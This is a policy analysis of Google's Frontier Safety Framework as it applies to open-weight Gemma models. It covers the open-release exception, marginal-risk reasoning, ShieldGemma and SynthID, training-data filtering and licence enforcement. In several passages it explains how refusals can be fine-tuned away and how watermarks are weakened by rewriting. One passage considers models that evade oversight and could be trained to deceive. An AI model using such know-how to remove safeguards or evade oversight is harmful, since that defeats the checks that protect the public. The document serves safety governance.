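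Google could combine a delay with a fixed limit in the same way. It could publish a Gemma model a year after the first Gemini model of similar ability, provided that the Gemini model had not come close to a CCL and Google had found no serious misuse while running it on its own servers for that year. Google would still have to test what abilities outsiders could add by fine-tuning Gemma. But it would already have a full assessment of a comparable model, and would often know before training a new Gemma whether it could safely publish the result.

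## What would the framework require if an open model reached a critical capability level?

*Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) does not forbid Google from publishing the weights of a model that has reached a critical capability level (CCL). If the model could help people carry out severe attacks, Google must protect the weights well enough and reduce the risk of misuse after release to an acceptable level. Google can waive the first condition if it judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks". The second condition has no such exception, and most open models at a CCL would probably fail it if Google applied it strictly. But Google applies the condition to itself and has not published who makes the decision.

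The question was still hypothetical in July 2026, when Helen King said that no Google model had reached a critical capability level. It may not stay hypothetical for long, because the last two generations of Gemma each matched a Gemini model that was about a year old.

### How the exception for open models grew

| Version | Where the exception appears | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | Nowhere | Nothing |
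| 2.0 (February 2025) | In a paragraph on adjusting the recommended security levels | CCLs for CBRN, cyber and AI research |
| 3.0 (September 2025) | In the criteria for accepting a model's risk | CCLs for misuse and AI research |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | In the same criteria, and in a paragraph on adjusting security levels | The same kinds of CCL, plus both TCLs |

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* would have made it very hard to justify openly releasing a model that had reached a critical capability level (CCL). If a model came close to a CCL before its safeguards were ready, Google "would put on hold further deployment or development" or add other protocols, so that no such model was released without appropriate safeguards. Those safeguards were meant to cover models "and their descendants", which for an open model would include variants made by people outside Google. The strictest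 level of safeguard was to prevent anyone from accessing the dangerous capability, and Google called the technical means of doing so an open research problem.

In version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) recommended a security level for each misuse CCL and added the exception. It wrote that it might adjust these security levels if its "empirical understanding of the risks changes", and gave the example of an open release that is worth its risks. The example is odd because deciding that a release is worth its risks doesn't reveal anything new about how large those risks are.

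Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) moved the exception into the criteria for accepting a model's risk, giving it more weight. Those criteria began with "if, for example", so Google could also have accepted a model on grounds it had not listed. Version 3.1 drops "for example", which makes the list less open-ended, but it also extends the exception to the TCLs. According to Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (2026), Version 3.1 was still the newest edition in late September 2026.

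The exception applies in the same words to every CCL, even the most demanding one in version 3.1, which describes a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI. Google recommends exceptional security for such a model and warns that unrestricted access to it "could be catastrophic". Google is very unlikely to publish such a model, so it would lose little by ruling this out in writing.

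### Why the exception covers only half the test

The security condition would effectively ban open releases if it had no exception, because a company cannot protect a model's weights from theft while also offering them for download. The exception removes that conflict, but the condition on misuse still applies.

The text implies that a model must meet both conditions before external deployment, although Google lists them without an "and" between them. Google notes that the misuse condition "is required only for external deployment", which would be pointless if a model could skip it by meeting the security condition. A separate rule allows external releases only after an internal review has found the remaining risk acceptable.

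Of the two conditions, only the open-release exception involves weighing benefits against risks. The misuse condition requires Google to have evidence that the release will not make harm more likely by more than an acceptable amount. Google does not list usefulness to researchers or small businesses among the factors for that judgement.

A model's benefits could still affect whether its risk is judged "acceptable". In a note on both conditions, Google writes that safeguards should be in proportion to the risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation". A reviewer who wanted to approve a release could use that phrase to accept more risk from a very useful model. But the reviewer would still have to defend a particular level of risk, which is harder than declaring that the benefits outweigh the risk.

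### A Gemma model at cyber uplift level 1

Suppose Google trains a future Gemma model that reaches cyber uplift level 1, the CCL for high-impact cyber attacks, and wants to publish the weights.

Google would first have to discover that the model had reached the critical capability level. If the model counted as a frontier model, Google would have to run a full assessment before releasing it. Google measures how much a model helps attackers compared with a world without generative AI, so Gemma could reach the level even if equally capable Chinese models already existed. Those models matter only later, when Google judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

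Google may skip the full assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if its internal reviewers agree. A public download could not qualify for this exemption, but Google could first let trusted testers use the model on Google's servers and then decide whether to release the weights.

The next step is to develop safeguards against the dangerous ability. Version 3.1 lists six that Google might use, most of which depend on a server.

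| Safeguard | Can Google use it on downloaded weights? |
|---|---|
| Safety training | Yes, but users can remove it |
| Monitoring and analysis | No |
| Account moderation | No, because users don't need an account to run the model |
| Finding and patching jailbreaks | Google can find them, but a patch reaches only people who install it |
| User verification | Only at the point of download, and a verified user can pass the file on |
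| Bug bounties | Yes, but with the same problem as patches |

The list is not exhaustive, so Google could add safeguards that suit open models better, such as removing dangerous material from the training data.

Google's handling of its latest flagship model, Gemini 4 Argon, shows how much the company relies on controlling access. Google announced the model on 30 September 2026 but withheld it from the public for the time being (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the first users were vetted cyber defenders in Google's Fairwind Program. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on safeguards that act while the model is running, account enforcement and trusted access. Google could not run a programme like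 this with published weights, because anyone could get the version meant for defenders.

**Residual risk.** Google then has to estimate the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. As an example of good evidence, version 3.1 describes tests in which the model refuses harmful requests and resists jailbreaks so reliably that attackers are unlikely to get around its safeguards. That evidence would mean little for an open model, because an attacker can train the refusals away instead of using a jailbreak.

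Google's other factors fit open models better. They include the chance that somebody will circumvent or deactivate the safeguards and the chance that the model will become more capable after the assessment. Both clearly apply to a model that anyone can fine-tune and connect to new tools. Unless Google had strong evidence that its safety training would survive fine-tuning, it should assess the model as if it would never refuse a request.

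Because the model has reached a CCL, Google must also write a **safety case**, a checkable argument that the severe risks are acceptably low. For a hosted model, much of that argument can rest on monitoring and on banning attackers. For an open model, Google would need other grounds, which could be that attackers already have something equally good or that defenders have fixed the flaws the model could find.

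Google's reasoning about cyber attacks gives the second argument some support. Version 3.1 recommends only moderate security for cyber uplift level 1, partly because automated defence and changes in society could limit the damage if someone stole the weights. Google is less hopeful about CBRN threats, some of which it considers hard to defend against. An open release at the cyber CCL would therefore be easier to justify than one at the CBRN CCL, though Google would have to show that the defences existed before it published the model.

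**Review and release.** An "appropriate governance function" within Google must find the remaining risk acceptable, after which the company can publish the model.

Google may update the safety case as it learns about incidents, but the update would not change the copies people already have. The original safety case therefore has to hold for as long as people can run those copies, which may be many years. Google's alert thresholds do not help with released copies either, because they only provide time to prepare before a future model reaches a CCL.

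Google plans one response that could still help after an open release. If a model at a critical capability level poses a serious risk to the public that Google has not reduced, the company aims to share information with governments, including test results and plans for reducing the risk. Governments could then warn hospitals and power companies about the kinds of attack to expect. A warning before the release would be better, because Google could still delay the release while they prepared.

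### When other companies' models count

Two factors in the residual risk assessment, the scope of the release and the capabilities of other public models, can have opposite effects for an open model. Google notes that small, private releases may carry much less risk than large, public ones, and publishing the weights is about as public as a release can be. But Google also considers its own release less likely to add much risk if another company's public model has reached the same level and has weaker safeguards.

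The second factor is the marginal risk argument, which Google used for the early Gemma models and has since written into the framework. In version 2.0, Google considered other companies' models only as a reason to lower the recommended security. Since version 3.0, it also considers them when deciding whether a release is safe enough.

The wording on security has also become looser. In version 2.0, Google could lower the security level if its model was no more capable than "widely available" models that had not demonstrably contributed to severe risks. In version 3.1, the other models only need to be "publicly available" and have weaker security. A competitor's model that had already helped someone cause serious harm could therefore justify lower security now, which the old wording ruled out. Google reasons that securing its own weights achieves little if attackers can get the same abilities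 elsewhere. That is often true, but it also means that the least careful company can affect how careful the others are.

Google does not explain how to combine the two factors. A simple way is to estimate how many attackers would gain something from the release:

added harm ≈ N × (1 − s) × h

Here N is the number of would-be attackers who get the model, s is the share of them who already have an equally useful one, and h is the average harm each of the others would do with it. As an example with invented numbers, suppose an open release reaches 1,000 would-be attackers and 90% of them already have a substitute, so the release helps 100. If Google instead offered the same model only to verified users on its own servers, 20 would-be attackers might get through, and the release would help 2. The competitor's model cuts the added harm by 90% in both cases, but the open release still adds 50 times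 as much harm as the hosted one. The difference in how many attackers each release reaches stops mattering only when nearly all of them have a good substitute.

As with the early Gemma releases, the fair comparison is with other open models, not with hosted ones. If Gemma refused harmful requests more often than a competing open model, that would count only weakly in its favour, because attackers can remove the refusals from both.

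Google's example refers to a "non-Google" model, a sensible restriction because it suggests that Google could not release one dangerous Gemma model and then use it to justify releasing the next. Google's approach is also more cautious than Meta's in one respect. Meta bases its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies. At Google, a competitor's model can make a release more acceptable, but it does not change whether Google's model has reached a CCL.

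### The exception at the lower levels

Google may first need the exception at a TCL, because a model that steadily improves at helping with CBRN attacks would reach the TCL before the CCL.

The requirements there are lighter. Google must still assess the remaining risk and have the result reviewed, but it does not need a safety case, and version 3.1 recommends no particular security level for the CBRN TCL. Lighter rules make sense for a smaller danger, but the boundary between the two levels is unclear. The GovAI researcher's review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, points out that Google does not explain how "significant" harm differs from "severe" harm in practice. Google's interpretation of these terms could therefore determine whether an open model that might help someone carry out a chemical attack needs a safety case.

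The other TCL is for models that might undermine human control because they are aware enough of their situation and good enough at avoiding oversight. Google can accept such a model if it finds that the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. This is reasonable for a hosted model, whose tendencies Google controls. For an open model, the finding would apply only to the version Google tested. Someone else could train the same weights to deceive users, and the model would still be able to do it well.

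### Who weighs the benefits against the risks?

The open-release exception takes up one clause, and Google does not describe how it would weigh the benefits against the risks. It does not say which benefits count, so they could include Google's own commercial gains from a popular model. It requires a safety case for the risks but sets no standard of evidence for the benefits. The wording is also weaker than in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, where the Gemma Team promises to share models only if the benefits "significantly" outweigh the risks. It is strange for the written standard to be lower for a model at a CCL than for an ordinary one.

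Google also does not name the people who would decide. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind gave three examples of bodies that might approve its response when a model crossed an alert threshold: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. Version 3.1 adds a one-paragraph section on governance that names none of these bodies. Google writes that it has clearly defined who is responsible for what, but it does not give the definitions.

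The GovAI researcher's review does not discuss the open-release exception, but its criticism of the governance section applies directly to it. Google has not explained who makes which decisions, who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. The review also finds that Google still relies on its own judgement with little accountability to outsiders. Google may involve outside experts "as needed" but does not commit to doing so at any particular point.

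The people who assess the risks may also have moved. In late August 2026, the Russian-language news article *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reported that 90 specialists who assess Gemini's risks would leave Google DeepMind in September and join the part of Google that handles public policy and government relations. The move could make them more independent of the people who build the models, or bring them closer to the people who defend the company in public. Without a named decision-maker, outsiders cannot tell which effect matters more for an open release.

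These gaps matter because a safety framework is meant to settle difficult questions before there is pressure to answer them quickly. When a model is finished and a competitor has just published a similar one, the benefits of release will seem concrete and the risks speculative. A rule that lets the company weigh the two however it likes gives little protection then.

Google's best reply is that nobody yet knows how to do the weighing precisely. Version 3.1 acknowledges that the science of AI risk assessment is still developing and that Google's assessments will often be partly subjective. Google DeepMind (2025) describes the framework as designed to address risks "in proportion to their severity". When it announced version 2.0, Google DeepMind argued that a proportionate approach to security balances reducing risk against "fostering access and innovation".

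This reply is strong because a flat ban on open models at cyber uplift level 1 could force Google to hold back a model when anyone could already download a stronger one. Holding it back would deprive small organisations of a tool for finding flaws in their own software and barely hinder attackers. A numerical formula would not be much better, since nobody can reliably estimate how many attacks a model will cause or how much a new research tool is worth.

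But that reply is a reason for Google to rely on judgement, not to keep its reasoning secret. Judges also weigh things they cannot measure, and they still have to give written reasons under their own names. Google could do the same without a better science of risk. It could name the body that decides, publish its reasons before releasing the weights, and ask outside experts to review those reasons. According to the GovAI researcher's review, Anthropic has already promised outside review of its risk reports under certain conditions. The case for outside review is stronger for an open release, because Google cannot correct a mistake by withdrawing the model.

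Other proposals leave room for judgement but require more evidence. *Beyond the Binary* recommends several tiers of openness, with each decision based on "demonstrated safety and contextual risk". Under this system, a developer would have to show that a model was safe enough for the next tier before opening it further.

If Google counts only the marginal risk of a release, it should also count only the marginal benefits. Defenders could use a model at cyber uplift level 1 to find and fix flaws, but Google can give many of them access on its own servers, as it did with Argon. The marginal benefit of publishing the weights is therefore the help it gives to people who cannot use a hosted model and to researchers who need to study the weights themselves.

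## Which safeguards still work after Gemma is downloaded?

Google publishes several safety tools for use with Gemma, including a filter for harmful content and a watermark for generated text. These tools help developers who want a safe product, but anyone who runs Gemma on their own computer can leave them out. Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data is more likely to work against someone who wants to misuse the model. Google filters Gemma's training data, but it has not said that it removes material about weapons or hacking.

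| Safeguard | What it does | Does it bind someone who does not want it? |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | Checks text or images for harmful content | No |
| SynthID Text | Marks generated text so that a detector can recognise it | No |
| Responsible Generative AI Toolkit | Gives developers guidance and software | No |
| Gemma Scope | Helps researchers study the models | No |
| Safety tuning | Teaches the model to refuse harmful requests | Only while they leave the weights unchanged |
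| Filtering the training data | Limits what the model learns | Partly, and mainly for specialised knowledge |

### Filters for text and images

ShieldGemma is a set of classifiers that Google built from Gemma 2 and released in 2024 in 2B, 9B and 27B sizes. A developer can run one on a user's request before Gemma receives it, on Gemma's answer before the user sees it, or on both.

The classifier receives the text together with a written policy, such as a ban on hate speech, and has to answer whether the text breaks that policy. As *ShieldGemma* (2024) explains, Google then compares the probabilities that the classifier gives to "Yes" and "No":

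score = P(Yes) ÷ (P(Yes) + P(No))

If "Yes" has a probability of 60% and "No" has 20%, the score is 0.75. The developer chooses the score above which content is blocked. A homework app for children might set it at 0.3, while a site for crime writers might set it at 0.8.

Google compared ShieldGemma with other classifiers on two public datasets and two of its own. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is perfect. An F1 score combines the share of harmful texts that a classifier flags with the share of flagged texts that are harmful.

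| Classifier | OpenAI's moderation dataset | ToxicChat | Google's test prompts | Google's test responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.812 | 0.704 | 0.825 | 0.743 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.821 | 0.694 | 0.828 | 0.753 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 0.805 | 0.729 | 0.830 | 0.758 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.790 | 0.254 | 0.782 | Not given |
| Llama Guard 1 (Meta) | 0.758 | 0.616 | Not given | Not given |
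| Llama Guard 2 (Meta) | 0.761 | 0.471 | Not given | Not given |
| WildGuard | 0.721 | 0.708 | 0.779 | 0.656 |
| GPT-4 | 0.705 | 0.683 | 0.810 | 0.713 |

WildGuard did slightly better than the 2B and 9B versions of ShieldGemma on ToxicChat, although Google claims that every size of ShieldGemma beats every rival. The public datasets are a fairer comparison than Google's own test sets, because Google trained ShieldGemma on examples from the same collection as those test sets. The smallest version is nearly as accurate as the largest, so a developer with little computing power can still run a decent filter.

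Even so, a classifier with an F1 score of 0.7 makes many mistakes. It could miss three in ten harmful prompts, and three in ten of the prompts it flags could be harmless.

ShieldGemma is also designed more for everyday moderation than for the severe risks in the Frontier Safety Framework. Its policies cover sexual content, hate speech, harassment, violence, obscenity and "dangerous content". Google's examples of dangerous content include building explosives and promoting terrorism, but not hacking or making biological weapons.

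**ShieldGemma 2**, released in 2025, is an image classifier built from Gemma 3 4B. It is trained to recognise sexually explicit, dangerous and violent content in both photographs and AI-generated images. Developers can also write their own policies, but Google trained the classifier only on these three categories.

*ShieldGemma 2* (2025) reports F1 scores of 88.6% for sexual content, 93.7% for dangerous content and 85.0% for violence on Google's own test of about 500 images per category. The best rival scores were 82.5%, 91.0% and 80.1%. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini caught every violent image, but about 60% of its alarms for violence were false. A filter with that many false alarms would frustrate users, and a developer might well turn it off.

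ShieldGemma 2 did less well on UnsafeBench, a dataset from outside Google, scoring 64.2% for sexual content, though this was still ahead of GPT-4o mini's 57.1%. It classifies one image at a time, so it cannot assess a conversation that mixes text and images. Google also did not design it to detect a harmless picture with a harmful message written across it.

ShieldGemma 2 appears to be the newest ShieldGemma classifier. Google trained the original ShieldGemma on English prompts only, and the *ShieldGemma model card* describes the same limit for the AI-generated images used to train ShieldGemma 2. But Google trained Gemma 4 on text in more than 140 languages, and three of its five sizes accept audio, which neither classifier can check directly. A company building a Hindi voice assistant with Gemma would therefore have to do much of the safety work itself.

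### A watermark in the choice of words

SynthID Text is Google DeepMind's method for marking text as it is generated. People cannot see the mark, but a detector can find it by looking for a statistical pattern in the words.

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives a probability to every possible next token, and separate software picks one at random according to those probabilities. SynthID Text changes only how the software picks the token. Dathathri, See and colleagues call their method tournament sampling in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (*Nature*, 2024).

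Suppose the text so far is "The weather tomorrow will be", and the model considers "mild" the most likely next word, followed by "wet" and "cold". A small tournament would work like this:

1. The software draws four candidates according to the model's probabilities: mild, wet, mild and cold. A likely word can appear more than once.
2. It calculates a score of 0 or 1 for each word in each round. The scores look random, but they depend on a secret key and the previous few tokens, so anyone with the key can calculate them again.
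3. In the first round, "wet" beats one "mild" and "cold" beats the other.
4. In the second round, "cold" beats "wet", so the software writes "cold".

| Word | Score in round 1 | Score in round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| mild | 0 | 1 |
| wet | 1 | 0 |
| cold | 1 | 1 |

The software breaks ties at random. Different preceding words would produce different scores, and "mild" might win. Averaged over all possible scores, each word comes up exactly as often as the model's probabilities specify, so the watermark need not make the writing worse. Dathathri and colleagues illustrate the method with eight candidates and three rounds, but generally used 30 rounds in their experiments.

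To check a text, the detector recalculates the scores of its words and takes the average:

average = (sum of all the scores) ÷ (number of rounds × number of tokens)

Ordinary text should have an average score of about 0.5, because each score is like a coin flip. Watermarked text should have a higher average, because high-scoring words tend to win the tournaments. The detector needs the key but not the language model.

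Google tested whether watermarking affected quality by sending a random share of real Gemini users' requests to a watermarked version of the model. Dathathri and colleagues analysed about 20 million watermarked and unwatermarked responses. The share of ratings that were thumbs-up was 0.01% higher for the watermarked version, and the share that were thumbs-down was 0.02% lower. Neither difference was statistically significant.

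This is strong evidence that the watermark does not bother users, but the team tested how well the detector works separately, on open models including Gemma 2B and 7B. The watermark was easier to detect than the best comparable method in texts of the same length. It added only 0.57% to the time Gemma 7B took to produce each token, so speed is not much of a reason to leave it off.

Watermarks are hard to detect in short texts because there is little evidence. With two rounds, ten tokens of ordinary text give 20 coin flips, and their average is typically about 0.11 away from 0.5, which is enough to hide a weak watermark. A thousand tokens give 2,000 flips, with a typical deviation of 0.011. More rounds help, though each adds less than the last. The Decoder reports that the method can work on as few as three sentences and becomes more reliable on longer texts.

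Predictable answers are also difficult to watermark. If someone asks for the capital of France, all the candidates will probably be "Paris", so the tournament cannot change the result. Working code often leaves little choice of wording too.

Google DeepMind (2024) acknowledges that thoroughly rewriting or translating a text can also greatly reduce the detector's confidence, although the watermark usually survives small edits. Han, Li and colleagues (2025) independently confirmed in *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google's SynthID* that changes that keep the meaning can make the watermark much harder to detect. A missing watermark is therefore poor evidence that a person wrote the text.

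Google can watermark text in the Gemini app because its own servers generate the text. Gemma runs on the user's computer, so the developer has to switch the watermark on. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that watermarking is difficult to enforce on open models. Even if a developer does use the watermark, Google cannot detect it without that developer's key.

Some companies have good reason to turn on watermarking, because the EU's AI Act requires providers of text-generating systems to make their output machine-readably marked. A fraudster running Gemma at home has no such incentive, and a watermark would not stop the fraud. At best, it would help investigators trace the text later.

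### Guidance for developers and tools for researchers

The Responsible Generative AI Toolkit collects Google's advice and software for designing, building and testing AI products. *Evolving the Responsible Generative AI Toolkit with new tools for every LLM* (Mullins, October 2024) announced that the toolkit would support any language model, not only Google's, and would include SynthID Text.

The toolkit is useful to a small company without safety specialists, but the Gemma Team's guidelines can only prevent careless mistakes. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* nevertheless presents them as a way "to mitigate malicious applications".

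Gemma Scope lets outside researchers study what happens inside the Gemma models, which they could not do with a hosted model whose weights they do not have.

At each point in a text, a model's internal state is a long list of numbers. Single numbers are hard to interpret because they often respond to several unrelated things. Gemma Scope contains hundreds of small networks called **sparse autoencoders**, each of which translates the internal state at one place in the model into a much longer list with few active entries. In its basic form, the translation is:

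c = ReLU(Mx + b)

Here x is the internal state and c is the new list. M and b are numbers that the autoencoder learns, and ReLU replaces every negative value with zero. The autoencoder also learns to rebuild x from c, so c has to preserve most of the information in x. Researchers hope that each entry in c will correspond to one recognisable idea. They could then check, for example, whether an entry linked to deception is active when the model gives a false answer.

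Most universities can't afford to train so many autoencoders, so Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, released a ready-made set for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and for some layers of the 27B model. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) reports that Gemma Scope 2 extends this to the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion weights. Gemma Scope 2 also includes transcoders, which imitate the calculation inside part of the network and so help researchers trace how one idea leads to another.

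Publishing weights benefits safety because outsiders may find problems that Google missed, and Google can use what they learn when it trains the next model. But their research does not restrict anyone who already has a copy of Gemma.

### What Google filters out of Gemma's training data

Gemma carries two safeguards in its weights, safety tuning and the filtering of its training data. Safety tuning mostly changes how the model responds, so the model may still have the knowledge behind an answer it refuses to give. Filtering the training data can prevent the model from learning that knowledge.

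Google describes its filtering only in general terms, as reducing unsafe output and removing personal and other sensitive data. The Gemma 4 team gives privacy as the reason for removing that data, so "sensitive" probably does not refer to weapons. In the model card for Gemma 4 31B, Google DeepMind says it filtered out child sexual abuse material at several stages. In its European disclosure of July 2026, Google says its filtering "may" also cover pornographic and violent content.

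None of these descriptions mentions biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or cyber attacks. Google may filter for them under a general heading such as "safety", but readers cannot tell. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, gave Google's European disclosure a C for transparency, mainly because Google gave general statements where the form calls for details.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that several leading developers, including the Gemma 3 team, had mentioned filtering harmful content, but none had explained precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked that it worked.

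### Can a model be kept ignorant?

O'Brien and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford ran the most direct test of whether filtering can protect an open model. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. The models differed only in their safeguards, so the team could see what the filtering did.

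The filter targeted biology that could help someone make a weapon. It first flagged every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist. The strict version removed all flagged documents, which made up 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in the final stage. A less strict version, used in the final stage, passed the flagged documents to a second classifier and kept those it judged harmless, reducing the share removed to 4.96%. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

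The team measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about topics closely related to biological weapons. The original test was too easy to guess because always choosing the longest of the four options scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also used a harder format in which the model had to rate each answer separately.

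The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder format. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, but **circuit breaking**, a method applied after training that disrupts how a model processes dangerous topics, worked slightly better than filtering. The team saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

Filtering did much better when the team tried to train the knowledge back into the models. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of related biology text. O'Brien and colleagues write that earlier safeguards consistently fail within several hundred steps or fewer. Harmless fine-tuning also did not restore the knowledge, but it quickly disabled circuit breaking. This matters for Gemma because most people who fine-tune it have ordinary purposes and could weaken a fragile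 safeguard by accident.

These results justify only modest expectations. 10,000 steps is not a lot of training, and someone able to do that much could probably do more. O'Brien and colleagues think suitable data would be harder to get than computing power. The WMDP datasets and tests, which are fairly harmless, cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise. Their view that data would be the harder obstacle is plausible, but they did not test it.

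The filtered models could also use dangerous information from a document the researchers supplied. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood every attack. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who has found such a document could read it without an AI model. This is more reassuring for their small models than for Gemma 4, which is much better at reasoning and using tools and might explain or combine documents that a novice would not understand.

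The experiments covered only one subject and fairly weak models of a single size. O'Brien and colleagues leave to future research whether filtering works as well on larger models.

Their explanation of when filtering works is especially relevant to Google. Other researchers had filtered toxic text out of training data and found that this sometimes made models easier to trick into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that removing examples does little to stop a model from being rude or trying to help with a crime, because neither requires precise knowledge. Detailed scientific facts, however, appear in only a small share of documents, and a model that never sees those documents is unlikely to work the facts out.

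If this is right, most of the filtering that Google describes for Gemma is the less durable kind. It targets offensive or unsafe responses, while the best evidence for lasting protection is for filtering out technical knowledge about weapons. Google still has good reasons to remove abuse material and private information, however well the filter resists tampering.

### Moonshot's test with hacking

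In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot tried something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with nearly 3 trillion weights. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), Moonshot removed cyberattack material from both the text the model learned from and the practice tasks used later in training.

Moonshot tested the result on its own set of tasks, in which a model has to exploit real software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

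| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |

The filtering doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor, Kimi K3. Without the filtering, it would have gained about 57 percentage points over Kimi K3, and the filtering removed only about a sixth of that gain.

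Hacking is probably harder to filter out than biology because it depends so much on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Kimi K3.1 Pro retained that skill, scoring 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, less than a point behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A model that good at programming can work out many attacks without having been trained on descriptions of them.

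Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid publishing weights that would extend what open models can do in cyber attacks. By its own figures it succeeded, since the unfiltered model would have overtaken DeepSeek's open model and the released one did not. This is the marginal risk argument again, and it has the same weakness, because a model can meet that standard and still be very good at hacking.

The scores also describe only the model as Moonshot released it. They do not show whether fine-tuning would restore the missing skill, which O'Brien and colleagues did test for biology.

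### Could Google do the same for Gemma?

Google could filter dangerous biology out of the next Gemma's training data, and *Deep Ignorance* suggests that this would take little extra computing power. Google would have to do the filtering before training begins, so the method cannot help with Gemma 4 or any earlier model that people already have.

Google uses Gemini to generate some of Gemma's training data, which makes filtering that data harder. The generated examples could reintroduce information that Google has removed from Gemma's web documents, so Google would have to check them as carefully as the rest of the data.

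Google also has a reason to keep biology in Gemma's training data, because it builds medical and drug-discovery models from Gemma. A broad blocklist might remove documents that those models need. Google could publish a filtered Gemma for general use and keep a version trained on more biology on its own servers, where vetted laboratories could use it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a related arrangement for hosted models, in which only trusted users can connect the model to a database of sensitive knowledge.

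If a future Gemma reached a critical capability level for CBRN threats, filtering its training data well could support the safety case the framework requires. Google would need evidence that the model lacked the relevant knowledge and did not easily regain it. It could train two smaller Gemma models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, and compare them before and after fine-tuning. It could then publish the scores and the share of documents removed without releasing the dangerous documents.

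## Did Gemma's licence restrain misuse, and what changed under Apache 2.0?

Google attached a list of forbidden uses to Gemma 1, 2 and 3, but it had little power to enforce the list against someone running a copy at home. It published Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no such list. The change probably added little risk, because the old terms mainly affected people inclined to obey them.

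### What Google forbade

Under Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, people accept the contract simply by using, changing or sharing the model, wherever they got the file. They must not break the law or do anything listed in Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy*, which dates from 21 February 2024, the day Gemma 1 came out. The main bans cover:

- child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and help with any crime
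- scams, phishing, malware and spam
- content that promotes hatred, harassment, violence or self-harm
- tracking people without their consent
- impersonating someone, or presenting AI text as human, in order to deceive
- sexually explicit content, unless it has a scientific, educational, documentary or artistic purpose
- attempts to get around safety filters

The policy does not mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, although the general ban on helping with crimes would usually cover them.

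Anyone who shares Gemma, or a model derived from it, must write the restrictions into their own agreement with the recipient. They must also include a copy of Google's terms, mark any files they changed and attach a short notice. Offering the model as an online service counts as sharing. If a university fine-tunes Gemma 3 and gives the result to a start-up, the restrictions bind both the start-up and the customers of its app. The notice may be all that a recipient sees. *Gemma3 / Notice*, a file on the download site Hugging Face, consists of two sentences that point to Google's terms.

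Google reserves the right to restrict "remotely or otherwise" any use that it "reasonably believes" violates the terms. The wording of this clause has not changed since at least April 2024.

Google claims a legal right in the clause, but it has the technical means to exercise that right only when Gemma runs on its own servers or a hosting company's. Google was able to remove Gemma from AI Studio after the model generated false allegations against a US senator, as TechRadar's *Google shutters developer-only Gemma AI model after a U.S. Senator's encounter* reports. It could also ask a company that hosts Gemma to cut off a customer.

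### What enforcement would take

Suppose a gang fine-tunes Gemma 3 on its own computer to write phishing emails. To stop the gang by using the licence, Google would have to:

1. Find out that the emails came from Gemma.
2. Identify the people responsible.
3. Show that the terms bind them.
4. End their licence, which obliges them to delete every copy of Gemma and every model they derived from it.
5. Sue them in Santa Clara County, California, if they refuse.
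6. Get the judgment enforced wherever they live.

Google made the second step slightly easier by restricting access to the official files. To download Google's *gemma-3-27b-it-qat-q4_0-gguf*, for example, people have to log in to Hugging Face and accept the licence. But the site approves requests immediately, and an account can be in a false name. Anyone who has the file can also pass it to others, who can then use it without logging in or accepting the licence.

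The third step is hard for the same reason. Someone who got the file from a stranger may never have seen the terms, so a court might not hold them to the contract. Google could sue for copyright infringement instead, but lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects weights, since a training program produces them. The phishing victims would also suffer most of the damage, but they did not sign the contract and usually could not sue under it.

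The police can prosecute the gang for fraud regardless of the licence's terms. People who already risk prison are unlikely to worry about a contract claim from Google.

Google probably had few occasions to enforce the licence in Gemma's first year, since the company still knew of no malicious use in March 2025. It could also have sent warning letters or requests to websites, which leave no public record.

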